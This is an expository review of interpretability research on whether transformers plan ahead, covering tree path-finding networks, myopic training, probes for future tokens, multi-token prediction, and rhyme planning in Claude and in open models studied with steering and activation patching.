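The Sokoban network can keep repeating its computation while the agent waits, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers per forward pass. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) explains how a small transformer finds a path within this limit.

The network has six layers with one attention head each. Its task is to output the path from the root of a tree to a goal node. Each tree has 16 nodes, and each node has at most two children. The input is a shuffled list of the tree's connections, followed by the goal and the root. After training on 150,000 trees, the network solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

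In a tree with the connections 1→4, 1→2, 4→7, 4→5 and 7→9, a path has to lead from 1 to 9. Node 1 connects to both 4 and 2, and the right choice depends on which of them leads to 9. The network works backward from the goal. The first layer stores the start of each connection at the position of its end, and copies the goal to the position where the network will make its prediction. The second layer looks up the connection that ends in 9 and finds 7, and the third finds 4 in the same way. The parent of 4 is 1, the current node, so the next step is 4.

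Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head carries only the identity of that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five connections, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

The tree network looks ahead without an evaluator. It represents nodes several steps away and uses them to choose the next one, but each node has only one parent, so it has no alternatives to score as it works backward. One of the two algorithms that Jenner thought would fit the Leela results also works backward. The tree network shows that a transformer can learn to work backward in a single pass, although a chess position, unlike a node in a tree, can have several parents.

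When the goal is more than five connections away, six layers are not enough to climb the whole path. The network then also climbs from other nodes in parallel, using input positions it no longer needs for anything else, such as commas. It joins these partial paths in its last layers. Disturbing these positions has no effect on paths of up to four connections and very little at five, but a significant effect on longer ones.

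The network also has a fallback that resembles a crude evaluation, comparing candidates only by whether anything follows them. In its last two layers, it lowers the scores of nodes without children and raises those of the current node's children. If the goal is still far away, a child without children must be a dead end, so this rule improves the guess.

It is unclear how far these results extend to other transformers. The network has separate tokens for a node at the start of a connection and the same node at the end, which makes the lookup easier, and the detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the connections from the leaves up to the root. On long paths, the heads in the last two layers no longer behave as the simple account predicts. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task in single-layer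 transformers, which write the path from the goal to the root as text and then reverse it. Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether large language models trained on ordinary text use similar mechanisms.

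## Does training on the next word make a language model prepare for later words?

The transformer that finds paths through trees learned a task that cannot be done well without looking ahead. Language models mostly learn from ordinary text, and their basic training scores only the probability they give to each next token. This training can still reward a computation that helps only with later words, because a transformer's attention lets later positions use what earlier positions have computed.

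Suppose a model is given the text "Anna put the key in the drawer and left. An hour later she went back to the". To predict a second "drawer", the model can read its activations at the first one. The prediction improves if those activations record that the key is in the drawer, even though the key's location did little to help predict "and", the word after the first "drawer".

Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error. The error at the end of the text depends on activations at the first "drawer", so the gradient reaches back through attention to the computation there. Let ℓ_j be the error in predicting the token after position j, and θ_i the weights as the model uses them at position i. The training signal for the computation at position i is

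∂ℓ_i/∂θ_i + Σ ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i, summed over all later positions j

The first term rewards a good prediction of the next token, and the sum rewards whatever reduces later errors, even if it makes the present prediction somewhat worse. A real model uses the same weights at every position, so training adds these signals together.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two explanations for why earlier activations help with later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position because it will be useful later, even though it is irrelevant to the next token. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to help later. For example, a representation of a sentence's topic is useful for almost every word in it.

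### Cutting the gradient

Wu and colleagues trained models "myopically" to separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but the gradient from a later error cannot pass back into them. Training therefore never rewards pre-caching, and later predictions can only benefit from breadcrumbs. The difference in error between a myopic model and an ordinary one, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

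They first tried a synthetic task in which pre-caching should be valuable. At each position n, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Its target is

y_n = z_n × [sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n) × x_n

When the switch is on, the model needs the sines of the previous ten numbers. Computing all ten at once is hard for such a small network. Computing one sine at each position and adding them up when needed is much easier. However, the sine of x_n is useless for the target at position n.

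The ordinary models learned to pre-cache. A linear probe could read the current sine after the first layer, and the models' error, scaled by p, was between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models' error was between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would give 1.26. The ordinary models pre-cached even at p = 0.01, when about 90% of the sines are never used.

On natural text the gap was far smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on passages of 64 tokens.

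| Model | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading the ordinary model's earlier activations | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the error by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so breadcrumbs provide about 94% of the benefit. The third row shows how much preparing for later tokens raises the ordinary model's error on the next one. A network that can use the ordinary model's earlier activations, but is optimized at each position only to predict the next token, has an error just 0.02 lower. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model of this size does little pre-caching.

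They then compared eight open language models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the myopia gap grew with size. They took this as a sign that larger models prepare for later words in a way that small ones cannot. However, these runs started from models that had already undergone ordinary training. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how much the myopic training disrupted what the models had already learned, and that disruption could also grow with size.

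### Preparation without prediction

The gap between myopic and ordinary training can be large even in small models. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny transformers on simple children's stories. Cross-entropy was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so the myopic models had not lost basic syntax.

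One of Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks illustrates what myopic models may have lost. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed the token "A" in the first half. A two-layer transformer can solve this by marking each position right after an "A", then looking up the marked positions. During the first half, the marks don't help predict the next token, which is random, and myopic models failed to learn the task.

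This is pre-caching, but the mark records something about the past, and the same is true of the location of Anna's key. The myopia gap therefore does not measure look-ahead. It can be large in a model that never represents a later word, and it can be small in a model that does, because a guess about a later word may help to predict the next one. For example, a model that expects "accountant" should give more probability to "an" than to "a", and myopic training would reward that guess.

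Rofin and colleagues identified a third source of seemingly useless information. Because every position uses the same weights, a computation learned because it helps at one position also runs at others, where it may have no use. In a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, weight sharing contributed more than pre-caching to the representation of squares that did not affect the next move.

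Rofin and colleagues then looked for a link between pre-caching and the prediction of later tokens in Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. They removed each of the model's internal features in turn and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. A high ratio of the first effect to the second suggests pre-caching. They also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The features that this map relied on tended to have low ratios, so the information that best predicts later tokens is mostly information the model uses for the next token. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But the result is an average over ordinary text, so it could miss preparation that occurs only in special places, such as the end of a line of verse.

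### Reading the future from activations

Later tokens should be partly readable from earlier activations even if breadcrumbs are the whole explanation. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single position reveals about later tokens in GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. In their example, the model continues the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York". They copied one layer's activations at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model still produced "New York".

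The best method used a prompt of ten artificial tokens, trained to bring out the information. It recovered the token after the next one in about 48% of cases, with accuracy highest in the middle layers. A table listing the most common successor of each token was right 20.1% of the time. The table is a fair baseline because the receiving run is also given the tokens in between, and seeing "New" is often enough to guess "York".

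Pal and colleagues measured these figures on favourable cases, using only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. So the later tokens that could be read from the model were often those that the text already made likely.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, attempted something more ambitious, reading features of a whole answer before the model had written any of it. They trained small probes on the activations of the prompt in models such as Llama-3-8B. The probes predicted six features better than chance:

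- the length of the answer
- the number of reasoning steps
- the animal that would appear in a story
- the option chosen in a multiple-choice question after an explanation
- whether the answer would be correct
- whether the model would take the factually correct side on a given statement

The probes did better on larger models within a family. They also predicted the length of an answer much better than the models did when asked to estimate it. Dong and colleagues call this planning, though they leave open whether the representations influence the answer.

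A probe could predict several of these features from the difficulty of the question alone. A difficult mathematics problem needs more steps, and a model is more likely to get an obscure medical question wrong. Dong and colleagues also always took the model's most likely token, so the prompt determined the whole answer. The prompt must therefore contain some information about the answer, whether or not the model has worked anything out in advance. Similarly, a probe could predict the later outputs of the model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model plans nothing.

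Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the activations that predict the animal in a story also cause the model to choose it. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduces an animal. On Llama-3-8B, their probe predicted the animal about as well as Dong and colleagues' probe had. They then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change.

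The words before the animal showed no sign of preparation either. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" enters a garage, but those adjectives would fit many other animals. The patching result doesn't rule out that the model had chosen an animal earlier, because the intervention left the rest of the prompt intact and the model could still have retrieved the choice from an earlier token.

A control experiment by Ma and Rui shows more clearly how far ahead tokens can be predicted from a model's layers in ordinary text. They let three models continue random passages from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, and trained linear probes to predict the token a given distance ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, probes in every layer did no better than always guessing the most frequent tokens. In rhyming couplets, where the rhyme comes on average eight tokens after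 the line break, the same kind of probe did far better.

The control shows that activations don't always carry an easily readable copy of the next eight words. They could still carry broader information, such as the topic or the length of the answer. A linear probe trained on 1,000 passages might also miss some rare words that the model had represented.

### When training supplies the right answer

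During training, a language model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, whatever it predicted earlier. This procedure is called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that it can prevent a model from learning to look ahead.

The test uses a graph in which several paths lead away from a start node. Suppose the paths are 5→8→2→7 and 5→3→9→4, and the goal is 4. The model is given the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write 5, 3, 9, 4. Only the step from 5 to 3 is difficult, because the right choice depends on where each path ends. Working backward from the goal makes this step easy too, because 4 has only one predecessor, 9, and the only predecessor of 9 is 3.

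Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct 3 before it has to predict 9. It can look up the connection that starts at 3 without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, training on the later tokens no longer helps it learn the route back from the goal.

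All the remaining training signal must then come from the first step. If finding that step takes four operations in a row, with ten candidates for each, there are 10,000 combinations, of which perhaps only one works. A method with three correct operations does no better than a random one, so training cannot improve the method gradually.

The experiments agree with this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan used 200,000 graphs to train transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right path only about as often as chance, which is 1/d for a graph with d paths. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end. Models trained on the reversed path, from goal to start, did much better, so they could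 evidently represent the solution but had not learned it when trained in the usual order.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that the same thing happens with stories. A writer may choose a backstory because of the resolution it makes possible, while a model in training can predict the resolution from the backstory it has been given.

The failure depends on the shortcut, however, and next-token training can teach look-ahead if enough of the tokens require it. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used binary trees in which the path branches at every intermediate node, so copying the next connection is not enough. Next-token training began to work on these trees with more data or parameters. This fits with the earlier tree network, which also learned to work backward from its goal.

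### Predicting several tokens at once

One remedy is to train the model to predict several future tokens from the same position. The model gets an extra output for each additional token, but after training it still writes one token at a time. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed at 50% with next-token training, however much data they used. Training the model to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

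Huang and colleagues explain the improvement with a simplified two-layer transformer and paths of three nodes. The additional output must predict the goal before the model has seen the middle node, and it reads directly from the first layer. This gives the first layer a clean signal to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then find the node that leads there. They proved that training produces this backward procedure in the simplified model, and they saw similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer.

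The benefit varies a lot between tasks. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a set of true-or-false values must satisfy every clause of a formula, predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On Countdown, where the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Training a model to predict additional tokens may also make it worse at predicting the next one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found this consistently in its comparisons. Its proposed alternative, training a network to predict its own next internal state, solved nearly all the path problems. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, did use multi-token prediction in its training. Better results on puzzles do not establish that such a model plans more when it writes ordinary prose.

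In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own tokens and gets a reward for the result. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this might encourage planning. If a model writes "a" where its intended noun needs "an", teacher forcing corrects the mistake at once, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to continue from the wrong article.

The evidence so far mostly concerns reasoning that the model writes out. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Their training data mixed many short answers with a few long worked solutions. Reinforcement learning enabled the models to solve new cases, partly by making their responses longer. A model that can write out its intermediate steps has less need to prepare them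 internally, so reinforcement learning might even weaken the pressure for hidden planning. Patching the same planned word in a model before and after reinforcement learning would test this more directly.

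## Does Claude choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

Preparing a later word in advance is more useful to a language model in a rhyming couplet than in most text, because the second line has to end in a word that rhymes with the first line and also makes sense. If the model writes the line without regard to its ending, any word that rhymes may not fit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, handles this problem. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

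The model might have improvised, writing most of the line freely and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it might have planned, representing a possible last word before starting the line and then writing towards it. The researchers expected improvisation and set out to show that the model does not plan, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers.

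### Features and attribution graphs

Many neurons in a language model's MLPs are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Claude's MLPs with 30 million features. It is "cross-layer" because a feature can contribute directly to the output of any later layer. Only a small share of the features are active at any moment, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a word, a topic or a rhyme sound. Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it. The "green" feature, for example, is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings.

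For each prompt, the researchers build a copy of Claude in which features replace the MLPs. The copy takes its attention weights unchanged from the real model's run. It also includes error terms, which add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. With the attention weights fixed, and leaving aside the rescaling step, the input to each feature is a sum:

input to feature t = Σ a_s × w(s→t) + contributions from the prompt's tokens and the error terms

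Here a_s is the activation of an earlier feature s, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to t. For example, a hypothetical rhyme feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "rabbit" feature contributes 2. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt to one output word. The researchers prune features that contribute little and group the rest by hand according to meaning. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

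Because the graph describes the copy, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues change a group of features in the real model and see what the model writes. To suppress a group, they set it to a negative multiple of its normal activation, so at −10× an activation of 2 becomes −20. To inject a word, they strongly activate features for that word that were inactive. The technique also holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some effects inside the model match the graph automatically. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

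### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The graph for "rabbit" has an important group of features at the line break, before the second line begins. Features for the rhyme sound are active at the word "it", and they activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The line-break features then support features for saying "rabbit" at the word "starving", where the model predicts the ending. If Claude had improvised, features for the rhyme and the meaning should have come together at the last word instead.

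The "rabbit" features seem to be the same ones that are active when the model reads about rabbits, so the carrot in the first line might have activated them without any planning. But the carrot would not explain why the "habit" features were active. When the researchers suppressed the rhyme features, the activity of the "rabbit" and "habit" features fell below 10% of normal.

They then measured how changes at the line break affect the ending, keeping the words "His hunger was like a starving" fixed.

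| Change at the line break | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2%, "crab, it" 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3%, savage 3% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% |
| Suppress the rhyme sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5%, dragon 3% |
| Suppress the rhyme sound, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

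Without the rhyme sound, the model still names animals that could be starving, but they no longer rhyme. When the "ee" sound replaces the original, the model names animals that fit the new rhyme. The sound therefore helps determine which words are candidates, while the words already written keep the ending sensible.

The researchers repeated the "green" experiment at each token in turn, and the change made "green" a likely ending only at the line break. If a strong injection simply made the model say "green", it should have worked at other tokens too. The line break is therefore a planning site, a position whose activations represent the planned word and influence whether the model writes it.

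### Words on the way to the rhyme

These results show forward planning, in which an early representation of a word helps to produce that word later. In backward planning, the planned word would also shape the words that lead up to it. To look for this, Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph, for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break support features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", and these make "like" more probable. When they suppressed "rabbit" after the model had written "His hunger was", the model continued with "a powerful habit", without "like".

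For a stronger test, the researchers had the model write the whole second line 500 times, sampling each word according to its probability. When they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green", 73% of the lines ended in "green". Only 17% did when the line already read "His hunger was like a starving", or 41% counting endings such as "gremlin green". When the model writes the whole line, it can choose earlier words that lead up to the injected one, as in "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green".

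The plan looks less settled in the same sampling without any intervention. "Habit" ended 34% of the lines, "it" (as in "had to have it") another 34%, and "rabbit" only 22%. The "rabbit" line appears when the model always takes its most likely next token. Once the line reads "His hunger was like a starving", the probability of "rabbit" has risen to 81%. So at the line break, Claude represents possible endings that influence what it writes, but it has not yet committed to one, and the ending depends largely on the words it happens to write along the way.

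The graph for "rabbit" includes only what contributes to "rabbit", so it would not show where the endings in "it" come from. Claude may have represented those endings at the line break as well, or found them while writing the line.

### Seventy per cent and about half

Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After the line "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", it normally wrote "Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit." A couplet about books would rarely end that way by chance, and the words "hop and bounce" lead up to "rabbit".

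One of the published successful examples ends in "a timid hare", although the researchers had injected "rabbit". The injected features evidently carry some of the word's meaning, so the model can end the line with a related word instead.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have no features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The injections' 70% success rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because an injection supplies a plan whether or not the model had one. It shows that Claude can usually use a planned word, but not how often Claude plans one on its own.

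Some poems show no planned-word features, perhaps because the transcoder missed them or because Claude was improvising. Finding out which would take a method that does not depend on the transcoder's features. For instance, researchers could replace all the activations at the line break with those from another poem. If this changed the ending, the transcoder would have missed the features. If it did not, Claude might be improvising, or its plan might be at other tokens.

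### What the two candidates show

"Rabbit" and "habit" are both active at the same token in the same forward pass. This is clearer evidence of several candidates than Cruz's results for Leela, which are averages over many puzzles. Both words fit the rhyme and each can shape the line that leads to it, so the candidates are more than a list of permitted words. In this couplet, Claude therefore passes the third of the five tests.

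Lindsey and colleagues go further and describe the model as considering alternatives and using representations of its goals to select behaviour that serves them. The planned word acts as a goal in the sense that the line leads up to it. Selecting by score would also require a step that measures how well each candidate would serve, and they identify no such step in their graph.

The softmax alone could explain why suppressing "rabbit" brings out "habit", as with Leela's two lines, so the candidates need not compete. Removing "rabbit" and rescaling the rest would bring "habit" close to 100%, and the measured figure was 95%. The "habit" features at the line break stayed at 98% of their normal activity when "rabbit" was suppressed, so they did not grow stronger. This is only weak evidence against competition, because the intervention technique can block indirect effects between features in the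 earlier layers. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, known weights make two rival directions weaken each other.

The activations of "rabbit" and "habit" might be scores for how well each word rhymes and fits the topic, with the more active word having more influence on the line. But activation at the line break cannot by itself determine the ending. The model ends the line with "habit" more often than "rabbit" when it writes the whole line, but much less often after "like a starving", even though the first line and the line break are the same in both cases. A score at the line break could still give one word an initial advantage that later words strengthen or reverse.

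The model writes towards injected words even when they don't rhyme, as with "green" after "grab it" and "rabbit" after "delight". If a later step checked candidates for rhyme, it should have given these words low scores, so either there is no such check or the injection was strong enough to overwhelm it. Researchers could test this by injecting rhyming and non-rhyming words at the same, much lower strength. If there is a check, the model should write towards the rhyming words more often.

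The graph does include a feature that lowers the probability of "rabbit" and raises that of fragments such as "ra" and "bit". It acts in the last layers, just before the model writes the word. Lindsey and colleagues found similar features in other prompts, including one that lowers the probability of "Austin" just before the model names the capital of Texas. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence in its next token, but aren't sure of their exact role. The feature in the "rabbit" graph is unlikely to be the step that compares rhymes, because it acts so late and on the word the model is already about to write.

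### What an attribution graph can miss

The lack of a scoring step in the graph is only weak evidence that Claude has none. The method takes the attention weights as given, so the graph doesn't show why the model attends to the line break when it reaches the last word. In the same work's example of Claude giving the opposite of "small", an important interaction seems to work by changing what attention heads attend to, which the graph doesn't show. If Claude favoured one rhyme by directing more attention to it, the graph wouldn't show that either.

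The error terms are another gap, because they carry part of the computation in a form nobody can interpret. The part that the features explain may also have the wrong structure. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose true computation is known. The transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that produces the same output, and the usual penalty for using many features can encourage this. In Claude, a step that compared "rabbit" with "habit" might therefore appear in the graph as direct arrows from each word to the ending. The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

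The experiments on the real model do not depend on every arrow being right, but they make large changes to the model's features. Setting features to −10 or −15 times their normal activation goes far beyond removing them, and may push the model into states it never reaches on its own. The changes probably did not merely disrupt the model, because the line endings still made sense and the effect depended on position. However, the experiments do not show how much "rabbit" contributes at its normal strength.

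Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls the Claude result qualitative and studies open models, where researchers can steer planned words in many more cases.

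### Planned words in newer Claude models

Anthropic's researchers have since revisited the carrot couplet with a tool that turns activations into text, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The tool consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The first receives the activations from one token and layer and writes a description of them. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description scores well if it preserves what the activations contain.

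The researchers applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its descriptions of the line break after "grab it" mention both a hungry rabbit and a habit. But the first model in the pair could have guessed these words, just as a powerful probe can compute an answer that the network has not computed. If the activations recorded only a carrot, a couplet and the sound of "grab it", a capable language model might supply the rabbit. The descriptions also contain plain errors. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites one that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that does not contain it.

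Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the plan by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then reconstructed activations from both versions. The difference between the two reconstructions, Δ, gave them a direction for steering the activations h at the line break:

h′ = h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|

At strengths α of 0.5 and above, no lines ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the researchers put the success rate at only about 50%, and some lines made little sense, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". They also note that the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely.

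They then replaced the activations at the line break with the edited reconstruction, rescaled to the original size. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Claude 3.5 Haiku write "mouse", provided the tool operated at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The Haiku result supports the original finding without using the transcoder. The replacement may have failed on Opus 4.6 because the plan matters most at a different layer, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

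A different tool gives one example of backward planning in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in a layer's activations affects the model's final activations at the same token and later ones:

J = average of ∂(final activations at token t′) / ∂(activations at token t), for t′ ≥ t

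The average covers a thousand varied prompts. Applying J and then the model's output step to an activation ranks the words that such an activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens shows "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model writes "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the directions for "fight" and "light", the model wrote "morning" in place of "coming" and ended the line with "light". The swap therefore changed a word before the rhyme, as backward planning requires. However, the researchers swapped the directions at every token, so the result does not show that this model plans the rhyme at the line break.

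The lens results also suggest that several words active together may not be separate plans. When Sonnet 4.5 reads a list that begins with "shark", the lens soon shows "whale", "fish" and other words that have not appeared, which the researchers interpret as a representation of the shared category. "Rabbit" and "habit" might similarly represent a shared rhyme sound. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku make this less likely for the couplet, because suppressing "rabbit" alone left the "habit" features active and led the model to write a different line that suited "habit".

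## Do other language models plan, and does the plan shape the words on the way?

Three studies from 2026 also looked for rhyme planning in open models, and their findings seem to conflict. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that planning is universal. Hanna and Ameisen examined the Qwen3 family and concluded that even its larger models seldom plan far ahead. Ma and Rui tested 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters and found a planning site at the line break in only one.

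Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. The three groups used different definitions of planning and intervened at different tokens. Only two tested whether a planned rhyme shapes the words before it.

### Changing the rhyme at a single token

Maar and colleagues wanted a simpler method than the transcoder that Anthropic had trained for Claude. They collected first lines of couplets for ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ight" and "-ing", with 85 lines per sound for computing steering vectors and 20 for testing. To change a couplet's rhyme from sound 1 to sound 2, they used the difference between two averages:

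v = 1.5 × (average activations for lines with sound 2 − average activations for lines with sound 1)

Both averages come from the same layer and the same position, either the line's last word or the line break after it. Averaging over many lines should cancel most of what the individual lines are about and leave the difference in sound. The researchers added v only at that token and let the model write the second line as usual.

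After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", for example, Gemma-2-9B normally writes "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards the rhyme "-ight", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model family tested. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produce a correct one. The clearest exceptions were two models that rhyme poorly even without steering.

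The researchers take this as evidence of forward planning, but the activations at "wing" also encode the sound of a word already in the text. Steering at "wing" would also change the rhyme of a model that improvises, because the model would use the steered "-ight" sound from that position when it later chose a rhyme. A successful change of rhyme therefore doesn't show whether the model planned or improvised.

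The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own. If steering the activations at the line break changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme there before starting the second line, and must use it later. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

### Which models use the line break

Ma and Rui compared the same two tokens by activation patching. One prompt has the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and another has the same line ending in "fear". Both prompts then start the second line with "and hoped that". They ran the "fright" prompt with one token's activations replaced with those from the "fear" prompt, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". One patched line reads "and hoped that someone would appear".

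They used five such pairs of prompts and sampled 20 lines for each. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they patched all layers at one token.

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time shows where in its 62 layers the rhyme information moves from the rhyme word to the line break. In the early layers, patching the rhyme word changes the rhyme, but patching the line break does not. This reverses around layer 30, and the effect at the line break peaks at 63% in layer 33. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%. A steering vector at the line break had a higher success rate, 85% to 95% across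 layers 30 to 40.

Ma and Rui traced most of this handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of the five attend almost only to the rhyme word. The researchers recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break in a run where only the rhyme word's activations came from the other prompt, then put just those outputs into an ordinary run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the layer where that works best. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

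Probes on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B could also predict the coming rhyme better from the line break than from the first word of the second line, even though patching the line break had almost no effect. The larger Qwen3 and Llama-3 models evidently use the first line's rhyme word when they produce a rhyme. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, probe accuracy did not clearly differ between the two positions. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

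The steering and patching results agree on every family that both groups tested. In both, Gemma-3-27B stands out, while Qwen3 and Llama show little effect at the line break. Ma and Rui tested no Gemma-2 models, so the Gemma-2-9B result doesn't conflict with theirs.

Results from very small models fit the same pattern. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and replaced all activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Injecting features for a particular word at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme stayed the same.

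*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), an earlier paper by Jacopin, originally reported that two of these models had a planning site like Claude's. The July 2026 revision corrects this to say that the injection worked at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, and not at the line break. An injection at that last token can raise the probability of a word the model is about to choose, even if the model has not planned ahead.

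### A sound or a particular word

Even in Gemma-3-27B, the line break may carry only a copy of the rhyme sound. The five heads move information from the rhyme word to the line break, and patching the MLPs there changed no rhymes, which would fit simple copying. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found separate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.

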